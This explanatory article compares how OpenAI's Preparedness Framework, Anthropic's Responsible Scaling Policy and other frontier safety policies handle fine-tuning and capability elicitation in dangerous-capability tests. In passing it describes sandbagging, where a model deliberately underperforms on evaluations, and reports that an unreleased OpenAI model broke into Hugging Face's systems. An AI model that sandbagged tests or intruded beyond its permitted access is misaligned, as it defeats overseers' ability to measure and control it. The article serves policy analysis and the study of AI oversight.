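# Promises to fine-tune AI models for dangerous capability tests in frontier safety frameworks

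## What fine-tuning for dangerous capability tests is and why developers promised it

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will add when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Recurring capabilities in these policies are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

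The result of a dangerous capability test depends a good deal on which version of the model the developer tests. All three companies wrote that they would consider what a model can do after further training as well as how it behaves when customers use it, though some committed to this much more firmly than others. This further training, usually called fine-tuning, uses a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A company worried about biological weapons can train a copy of a new model on biology problems until it stops improving, and then test it. The copy stays inside the company, and its score estimates how capable somebody else could make the same model.

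### From threshold to safeguards

A framework starts from a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces this threshold in a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

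Nobody can test that directly, because novices would have to try to build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, METR lists three: trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench.

Someone then has to turn the results into a formal decision, called the capability determination. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. In April 2025, it concluded that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three categories OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reported this in the models' system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

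Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if the company determines that a model has reached the High capability level, it does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. How far this wording binds OpenAI is disputed. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that developers have published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

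OpenAI carried out this whole process publicly in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August, after preliminary tests, the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet made a determination but was already restricting network and tool access, adding protection for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and pausing work on Astra that fell short of the stricter rules. It announced its determination on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, writing that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

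### Why a failed test settles little

The finding on o3 and o4-mini rests on weaker evidence than a finding like the one on Astra, because it depends on what the models did not do rather than on what a model did. A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill, but it can also fail because it refuses, submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, or receives instructions cut off by a bug in the testers' software.

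METR (2024), in guidelines for testers, sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures, ethical refusals among them, go away with a little training data, a bug fix or a better scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts). Testers should repair them or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, say. Testers should try to train or engineer these away on a set of practice tasks, then let stand whatever remains on the actual test.
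- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step with great care may run out of budget on a long task. Testers can treat these failures as spurious, or work on them during practice and accept the rest.

METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it wrote the guidelines, and it called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

A test score is therefore a lower bound, meaning the model can do at least this much. Capability elicitation is the general name for everything testers do to raise the score, including prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Under-elicitation is when more effort would have raised the score. In a passage of its 2025 framework that METR reproduces, OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post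 on that version, agrees but finds this unsatisfying because the tests are meant to put an upper bound on what a model can do.

Fine-tuning gets testers closer to an upper bound on what a model can do than prompting does. If a team with full access to the model, good data and expert advice trains it on a task and the model still fails, an attacker with less access, data and expertise will probably fail too. The Alignment Forum essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives two reasons this inference can be wrong: a model might do better with some inhuman strategy than by imitating the human demonstrations in its training data, or the training might need more examples than the testers have. Failure after serious fine-tuning is therefore much better evidence of inability than failure without it, but it isn't proof.

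Outside evaluators have a further reason to want active elicitation, because it makes a test harder to game. As METR points out, they may suspect that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the test's particular tasks while the model keeps most of the underlying ability.

### Four versions of the same model

Testers can put four versions of a model through the same test, each with more of its ability exposed than the one before.

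The released model refuses some requests and includes any filters the developer has built around it. Testing this version shows what an ordinary customer would get and how well the safeguards hold. It is a poor way to measure what the model could do, because the model scores zero on a task whether it refuses or is unable to do it.

A helpful-only model follows instructions and does not refuse harmful requests. The developer either leaves out the refusal training or fine-tunes the refusals away, which METR expects to take little training. Testers can then see knowledge that refusals would have hidden, but removing refusals does not make the model more skilled at the dangerous task. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it fine-tuned a model for its tests even if it only removed refusals.

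The next stage is to test the model with tools and a scaffold. METR's minimum is step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model's working memory. Many of the capabilities that matter in cybersecurity only appear at this stage, because an intrusion takes many steps that a model can't carry out if it can only write text. OpenAI's finding on Astra includes the same condition, "with the right tools and access".

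The last version is the task-specific fine-tuned model, a copy that the developer has trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous task. It can reveal skills the model almost has, where it knows most of what it needs but applies that knowledge badly until it has been trained on a few thousand worked examples. It is also the most expensive version to make, because each danger needs its own training data and experts to judge the answers. Testing this version can also overstate the model's ability. If solutions to the test tasks get into the training data, a high score reflects memory, so METR tells testers to keep them out.

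### Who could fine-tune the model

A developer has reason to care about the last of these versions only if an outsider could make one too. An outsider could do this in three ways.

An outsider can steal a model's weights and train them on anything, out of the developer's sight. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this danger begins once the model is trained, however long the release takes. A company can take a product offline, but stopping work on a model it already has does not end the risk of theft. METR therefore wants developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before using them widely inside the company.

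The developer can publish the weights itself. Anyone can then fine-tune the resulting open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies if it later changes its mind.

The developer can also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and runs it on its own machines. The developer keeps some control because it can screen the examples, monitor use and close the account. But according to excerpts collected by METR, OpenAI's 2025 framework lists opening such a service and releasing weights among the changes that can make an old capabilities report out of date.

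How attackers are likely to gain access to a model affects how much fine-tuning a fair test should include. OpenAI's 2025 text ties the effort to the access attackers would have, and its example of when to fine-tune is a planned release of the weights. In its policy of the same year, Anthropic assumed that the weights could be stolen.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a company has a model ready for release. Its framework has one biology threshold, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a novice make a known pathogen. As a proxy for that ability, the company's biologists wrote 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. They agreed in advance that if the model answered at least 60 correctly, they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

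| Version tested | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped model | 70 | 12 |
| Helpful-only model | 0 | 38 |
| Helpful-only model with literature search and repeated attempts | 0 | 49 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on 5,000 similar questions with expert answers | 0 | 66 |

The shipped model answered 30 questions and got 12 of them right, or 40 percent. The helpful-only model got 38 percent of all 100 questions right. Removing the refusals let the testers see how good the model already was at biology, but didn't make it any better. Tools added 11 right answers, and fine-tuning added 17 more, which took the model past the threshold.

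If the company had stopped at 49, it would have determined that the model was below the threshold and released it with ordinary protections. At 66, it has to test further, perhaps with a trial in which novices plan harmless laboratory work with the model's help. If that trial confirms the result, the company determines that the model has reached the threshold. Before release, it then needs safeguards that hold up against determined misuse and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. If it had planned to publish the weights, it would have to hold them back or train a less capable model, because outsiders with their own copy could strip out refusals and run the model without filters.

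No customer can reproduce the fine-tuned score in the last row, because the company guards its weights and sells no fine-tuning service. For judging the filters on the public product, 49 may therefore well be the better number. But the determination is supposed to settle how well the company must guard its weights, so the company cannot justify leaving out the fine-tuned score by assuming that it already guards them well enough.

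### Test copies and fine-tuned products

"Tested a fine-tuned model" can mean two things. The developer may have fine-tuned a copy to measure risk, as in the last row of the table, with no intention of selling it. Or it may have fine-tuned a model to make a product and tested that product before launch. Nearly every chat assistant is a fine-tuned product, since developers use fine-tuning to teach a raw model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A test of such an assistant is a test of the shipped model.

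Specialised products make it easier to confuse fine-tuning for a dangerous capability test with fine-tuning for a product. In August 2026 Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* pointed readers to news of GPT-5.6-cyber, which OpenAI had made less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers. However OpenAI built it, this model is a product used by people outside the company. Its test results can't replace an attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible, and they have no bearing on biology. When a system card mentions fine-tuning, it helps to know what the developer trained the copy to do and whether customers will use it.

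### How METR compares the frameworks

METR treats full capability elicitation as a standard component of a safety framework. The first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and METR found an intention to elicit full capabilities in all three frameworks. The latest edition (December 2025) covers twelve companies, and METR finds this intention in seven of their frameworks (the original three plus Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon). It does not list Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA under this heading, although all twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment. METR presents the comparison as a description and makes no recommendations in it.

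METR distinguishes between fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing and fine-tuning that improves its performance on the relevant tasks. It says that tests with fine-tuning help a developer anticipate what could happen if the weights were stolen, and that they matter most when users can fine-tune the model or when the developer may get better at fine-tuning later.

The seven companies agree on much less than the shared heading suggests. In the passages that METR quotes, Google DeepMind mentions scaffolding and "other augmentations", Meta mentions tools and scaffolding, and Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" without naming a method. Anthropic commits to basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals, and says it will consider what an attacker could gain from further fine-tuning. G42 lists fine-tuning among its techniques. Microsoft comes closest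 to promising task-specific fine-tuning, but its wording allows it either to train the model to do better at the capability under test or to prompt and scaffold the model well.

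## OpenAI's framework texts, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. In the beta, it promised to fine-tune copies of its models for each kind of misuse it tracked and to test those copies. In version 2, it dropped that promise and instead said testers should fine-tune a model if, for example, the company plans to release the model's weights.

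### The promise in the beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included AI research and a model's ability to copy itself. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. The first reason OpenAI gave for assessing the categories separately was that fine-tuning, tailored prompts or extra software may bring out more of a model's ability in one category. OpenAI would therefore test models enhanced in these ways.

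The detailed promise is in the part on pre-mitigation risk, the risk a model poses before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it would evaluate models without safeguards, using both base models with well-made prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A misuse vector is a route to harm, such as turning a known software flaw into an attack. The promise therefore went beyond removing refusals to include fine-tuning copies of a model, each trained for one danger.

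OpenAI wanted to measure the "worst known case", which it explained as a model specifically tailored to the domain. The word "known" limits the promise to the best techniques testers knew of, and OpenAI did not claim that nobody would later find better ones.

OpenAI said it would repeat these tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not define effective compute, but the term usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. For example, a method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

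This would have been a lot of work. A model trained with ten times its predecessor's effective compute passes three doublings, at two, four and eight times. With just one fine-tuned copy per category at each doubling, OpenAI would have had to make and test twelve copies before finishing the model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also described the beta as a plan to fine-tune for dangerous capabilities and test at least every time effective compute doubled.

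The wording makes no exception for models whose weights OpenAI plans to keep private. OpenAI did not specify how much training data to use, how long to train, or how to judge whether the fine-tuning was good enough, so a quick run on a few hundred examples could have technically satisfied the promise. Some of the sample evaluations in the document's template scorecard give the model a scaffold or a command line, but none involves a fine-tuned copy.

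In the beta, OpenAI also did not promise to publish the results, so it could have run every promised test without the public knowing. Its board and staff would see the reports and decisions, and independent auditors would check the scorecard evaluations as often as the Safety Advisory Group decided.

### What the pre-mitigation score triggered

OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations twice, on the model without safeguards for the pre-mitigation score and on the model with safeguards for the post-mitigation score. The pre-mitigation score had these consequences:

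- At high, or when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach high, it had to harden its security against theft of the model. It also could not deploy the model until safeguards had brought the post-mitigation score down to medium.
- At critical, it had to bring the post-mitigation score down to high before developing the model further. It also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

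Adding filters and refusals could lower the post-mitigation score enough to allow a release, but the security requirement would remain because it depended only on the pre-mitigation score. A fine-tuned test was the right one for setting that requirement, since it measured roughly what a thief could do with the stolen model.

One of OpenAI's example scenarios shows how much depended on elicitation, or how well testers can bring out what a model can do. The testers discover a much better prompting technique and, using it, project that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. Although the plan for the model hasn't changed, OpenAI then has to stop training it until the company has sufficient safeguards, and the team tests both the worst-case version and the safeguarded version every month.

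The main objection in the Effective Altruism Forum post was that the thresholds were so high as to be a fatal flaw. If the thresholds for high and critical risk are too high, even a careful test with excellent fine-tuning may correctly rate a dangerous model as medium, and OpenAI can deploy it.

### What changed in version 2

In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI replaced the worst known case with a specific attacker as the standard for its evaluations. The evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might cause a harm and how) could get out of the model OpenAI plans to deploy. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, which may have to be a separate variant. They should then adjust this setup to the access they expect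 attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests should measure | The "worst known case" in each category | What the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model |
| Refusals | Copies with no safeguards | A version with negligible refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Copies designed for the particular misuse vector | Depends on expected access, with a release of weights as the example |
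| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute rises more than 2x, among other occasions | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts point to a severe risk |
| Publication | No promise to publish results | Scope of testing and evaluations for major deployments |

The beta framework required testing the last of the four model versions described earlier, the one fine-tuned for the specific task. By default, version 2 of the framework uses the third, a helpful-only model with tools and a scaffold. Any fine-tuning in that default is only to remove refusals.

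Some of the changes made the framework stricter or clearer. The beta had no promise like the one in the last row of the table. OpenAI also widened the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it easier for a model to reach. In the beta, a model met the part of the threshold about finding flaws if it could develop exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects". In version 2, it only has to do so in many hardened, critical real-world systems.

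Straight after the passage on access, OpenAI admits that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. It says it accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve, but it sets no margin. Its automated tests have preset scores, called indicative thresholds, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it does not have High capability and recommend no further action. The group can consider how close the result was and how hard the testers tried, but OpenAI does not say how much weight to give either.

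### Matching the test to the attacker's access

The new principle is reasonable when attackers can only reach a model through a filtered product. They cannot train the model, so the score of a fine-tuned copy measures a danger that nobody outside the company can create. Testing a version without refusals already favors the attackers, who would first have to get past the safeguards. Once a company publishes the weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model, so the company's testers should too. OpenAI did this later in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

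A thief who copies the weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but OpenAI presumably does not expect a theft in the way it expects a release it has planned. Version 2 requires strong security controls for models that reach High. Suppose testers leave out fine-tuning because OpenAI expects to keep the weights, and the model scores just below High. The framework then does not require the stronger security for that model. If someone steals it and fine-tunes it past the threshold, OpenAI will have been exempt from improving its security partly because it was confident in that security. This could not happen as easily under the beta, where the fine-tuned score was supposed to determine the security.

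Two things make the problem less serious. First, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally determining that it has. Second, the High threshold for biology concerns novices, who are unlikely to break into OpenAI, copy the weights and train the model competently. A government that could do all this probably has its own biologists, so it would not be a novice.

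I don't think this second defence works as well for cybersecurity, where a government's hackers would benefit directly from a stolen model.

Even in biology, a thief could share or publish the weights, and novices could then get a copy that someone more skilled had already fine-tuned. Version 2 does not specify which thieves, if any, the testers should consider.

Fine-tuning services fit the principle better, although the example in section 3.1 only mentions weights. If customers can train the model on their own examples, testers should find out what an attacker could achieve with training data that passes the company's screening. Section 3.2 partly provides for this by bringing an existing model back under the framework if enabling fine-tuning makes its old capability or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI can also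 limit who gets the service, since its list of possible safeguards includes varying fine-tuning access by customer.

A company decides when to open a fine-tuning service, so it can run new tests first. Theft of a model's weights comes without warning, and the company may not notice it for some time, so it has to run tests that cover theft while it still expects to keep the weights.

Testers might also need fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This applies even to a model that no outsider will ever be able to train. In version 2, OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for further research. It suggests responding with either an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, for which fine-tuning is one candidate, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

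### Models derived from other models

Under section 3.2, the framework also covers OpenAI's incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In footnote 6, OpenAI adds that if it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that is below High (quantizing means storing the weights with less precision so that the model needs less computing power to run), the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

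This presumption is sensible for most products. Fine-tuning a model to write in a friendlier tone will not teach it virology, and repeating every test after every small update would take time testers could spend on new models. The footnote is less reassuring for a model fine-tuned on laboratory work or hacking, where a gain in dangerous ability is quite likely. OpenAI would then have reason to reassess the model, but it would need to test it to know how large the gain was. The presumption is also weaker if testers placed the parent model below High without fine-tuning it. They would not have measured how much fine-tuning could increase its dangerous abilities, but the footnote would still extend their finding to models fine-tuned from it.

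### The change log and the arguments over the revision

Version 2 includes a change log of twelve items. In item 6, OpenAI says the new text on elicitation provides "more detail" and makes clear that the company will consider a range of techniques. The new text is indeed more specific about settings, refusals and scaffolds. But OpenAI does not mention in any of the twelve items that it had stopped promising fine-tuned versions for each misuse vector, or that it had removed the compute trigger.

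OpenAI's change log listed the removal of the low and medium levels, the move of persuasion to other policies, and the lower priority of safety drills. OpenAI also called its old practice of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The log did not mention the removal of the fine-tuning promise. This may have been an oversight, or the drafters may have thought of the new wording as a refinement of the old. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly objected to the omission in 2025.

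OpenAI's general argument for the revision was that advances in reasoning brought new capabilities with less training than before, so it could release better models more often and wanted evaluations that could keep up. Version 2 therefore relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts, when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for dropping the fine-tuning promise, but the argument applies because each fine-tuned copy needs its own training data and experts, which is hard to manage several times a year. The compute trigger had also become less useful if models could improve a lot without much more training.

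The speed argument doesn't rule out all fine-tuning, though. OpenAI wrote that periodic deep dives should validate the automated tests, and it could have promised a deep dive on a fine-tuned model, perhaps once for each new generation of models. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for such a test but doesn't require it to.

The main argument against the change is that OpenAI lowered the standard for elicitation just when it expected its results to get close to the thresholds. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had so far relied on its models' limitations for confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. A rough test is good enough for a model far below a threshold because better elicitation would not change the result, but near the threshold it easily could, as in the earlier invented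 example.

Critics at the time had wider complaints. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and the thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together clearer, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers for which OpenAI has identified a threat model. His objection also matters for elicitation, because in version 2 OpenAI tells testers to imitate the attacker in the threat model. If the threat model leaves out an attacker who steals the weights, the tests will not cover that attacker.

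### No third version so far

OpenAI said in version 2 that it would review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework about its legal obligations, and wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

That August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. By then one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to bring monitoring, alignment and security together in the framework, across both training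 and deployment. The announcement covers all three in detail but does not mention fine-tuning models for capability tests. This is understandable, because OpenAI was mainly reacting to what its own models might do during training and testing, while fine-tuned tests mainly serve to anticipate outside attackers.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. That is true of the basic scheme, in which dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards, but the rules on elicitation date from 2025.

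OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, its highest level, though it did not promise to. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra Critical and still linked to the framework from April 2025.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by the start of December 2026. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI also kept using the existing levels. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had given that rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws. Later that month, OpenAI's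 *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Section 3.1 of version 2 therefore still seems to be the current text on fine-tuning in capability tests.

OpenAI's most recent proposal would set capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Like effective compute in the beta, perplexity could serve as a general sign that a model has improved enough to test again. It can't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so developers would still need dangerous capability tests and would still have to decide whether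 to fine-tune the model for them.

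## Anthropic's policy texts, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy twice since publishing it in September 2023. Under the first version, a model counted as dangerous if cheap fine-tuning could make it dangerous. Anthropic moved fine-tuning into the rules for testers in the second version, from October 2024, and firmly promised only a basic kind. The third version, from February 2026, has no rule on how hard testers must try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities, by fine-tuning or otherwise.

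### Safety levels in version 1.0

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its main model at the time, at ASL-2. Claude 2 could give some information relevant to weapons, but Anthropic judged that this did not yet add significantly to the risk.

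A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level required its own containment measures, mostly security against theft of the weights, before Anthropic trained a model of that level, and its own deployment measures before anyone used the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay the release if these measures were not ready. A test result could therefore stop a training run, as it could under OpenAI's beta framework.

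### The 1 percent rule

Fine-tuning was part of the definition of ASL-3. A model met the definition if it had one of two dangerous capabilities "either immediately, or with additional post-training techniques" costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic defined these techniques as the best elicitation methods it knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering.

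Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model, so the limit is $2 million. The finished model can't help a novice make a pathogen. If $600,000 of fine-tuning on biology problems would give it that ability, the model is already ASL-3, even though nobody has done the fine-tuning. If the cheapest way to give it that ability costs $5 million, the model is not ASL-3.

If testers spend $100,000 on fine-tuning, see no dangerous ability and stop, they haven't shown that the model is below ASL-3, because they have spent only a twentieth of what the definition allows for. Anthropic did not require testers to spend the full 1%, but they could not properly place a model below ASL-3 without some idea of what the model could do after fine-tuning at that level of spending.

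Anthropic based the rule on the risk that a model could be stolen. It wrote that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusals were probably irrelevant to whether a model was ASL-3. Anthropic meant the level to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and abilities.

Unlike OpenAI's beta, the rule had the advantage of specifying a number. Tying the limit to training cost was an odd choice, though, because a thief's budget does not depend on what the developer spent. For a model that cost $20 million to train, the limit would be $200,000, and a well-funded criminal group might easily spend more. For a $2 billion model, it would be $20 million, probably more than most such groups could spend on fine-tuning.

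It is also unclear what counts towards the 1%. Version 1.0 refers to cost, while Anthropic's later changelog refers to "1% of compute". In biology the difference could be large, because paying experts to write and check the training examples may cost more than the compute.

### What version 1.0 required of testers

In the Evaluation Protocol, the part of version 1.0 on when and how to test, Anthropic warned that serious evaluations might take a long time, "since they will likely require fine-tuning". This is a prediction and not quite a promise. Anthropic was firmer about the general standard, writing that it was important to test with close to its best elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating what someone could get out of a stolen model. Testers also had to make a proper effort to avoid false negatives caused by refusals.

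Anthropic's clearest commitment to fine-tuning was to fine-tune models that were still in training before testing them. Such models may do badly on a test because they haven't yet been through the later stages of training that make them usable. Anthropic also said it might move to full fine-tuning at high safety levels. This fine-tuning makes an unfinished model testable, but it doesn't specialise the model in anything dangerous.

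Testers could also work in stages. They might give the model a multiple-choice test first and run a more thorough evaluation only if it did well. This saves a lot of work on weak models. It also means a low score without fine-tuning could exempt a model from the fine-tuned test.

Anthropic gave much more detailed instructions in an appendix on autonomy, which covers whether a model could gather resources and survive on its own. It planned these tests with advice from ARC Evals, which became METR. The appendix lists five placeholder tasks, each of which should take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One task is to exploit a database flaw to get free use of a service.

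Before the test, the developers should train the model in general computer use, including on tasks "in the same vein as but not identical to" the test tasks. They should also train it to use common command-line tools and not to refuse. This is task-specific fine-tuning, but without the test tasks in the training data.

The scoring was generous to the model too:

- The model had up to ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily improve.
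- Passing half of the tasks was enough to trigger the ASL-3 response. With five tasks, that means three.
- Each try had a budget of roughly $1,000, so the five tasks could cost up to about $50,000 to run.
- A person had to read the records of the attempts and work out why the model had failed. If it kept giving up early, for instance, the testers might adjust the scaffold or the training.

Version 1.0 doesn't say how testers should train the model for evaluations of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic was still developing those evaluations with outside experts, and the appendix on misuse explains how it would design them. OpenAI's beta framework, published three months later, was broader in this respect because it promised fine-tuned copies for each misuse vector.

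### The buffer and the schedule

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. The three-month tests were meant to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable without further scaling.

A model could pass a dangerous level during a fourfold increase in effective compute, before the next test. Anthropic therefore set its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to be dangerous as to trigger the test.

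For example, suppose a model triggers the test at 100 units of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 600. In the worst case, the developer tests it at 99 units and it doesn't trigger the test. The next test comes at 396 units, and the model triggers it. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600, which gives the testers some time to finish their work.

The factor of 1.5 is also the entire margin for poor elicitation. Suppose the testers leave out fine-tuning that would have improved the model as much as doubling its effective compute. A model at 198 units then scores only as well as it should have at 99, and it passes as safe. The next test comes at 792 units, well past 600. A three-month test might catch the model in between, but the compute schedule alone would not.

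Under version 1.0, if it became apparent that testers had under-elicited a deployed model and that the model could pass the dangerous capability tests, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and assess existing uses for serious risks.

### What Anthropic admitted about the first year

When it published version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to version 1.0. The review is still on the policy's update page, where Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings:

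- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the delay let its teams refine their elicitation.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with new ones without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required. Anthropic believed the new tests were better.
- Some evaluations lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting".
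- In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions, because its techniques could not give confident ones.

The third admission matters most here. With best-of-N, testers let the model answer several times and keep the best answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, they ask it to reason step by step. Both take far less effort than fine-tuning, and METR counts step-by-step reasoning as part of the minimum for a test. Anthropic's own standard was to come close to its best techniques, but some of its evaluations left out widely known ones.

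Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically. It did not name the evaluations or say whether they had used fine-tuning. It had documented the gaps in an internal Capability Report, so outsiders had to trust its assessment of the risk. But Anthropic disclosed the gaps voluntarily, and without the review outsiders would have had little way of knowing about them.

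### From a number to a realistic attacker

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the 1% rule and the 6x buffer with more general requirements to match the efforts it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how much further scaling and research would improve the model. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons: specific methods may go out of date as research advances, and the science of evaluations is not mature enough to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

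Anthropic also lengthened the interval for testing improvements in post-training from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. On the update page, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
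|---|---|---|
| Post-training effort to allow for | Less than 1% of total training cost | What a realistic attacker could use |
| Training of the test model | On similar tasks, for the autonomy tests | Basic fine-tuning, as a minimum for every threshold |
| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | At 4x in effective compute or after six months |
| Margin below the danger level | A 6x buffer | Informal forecasts |
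| What keeps a model at the lower level | It does not trigger the preset tests | Anthropic makes a case that it is far enough below the threshold |
| Cybersecurity | One of the misuse risks for ASL-3 | Ongoing assessment, with no threshold |

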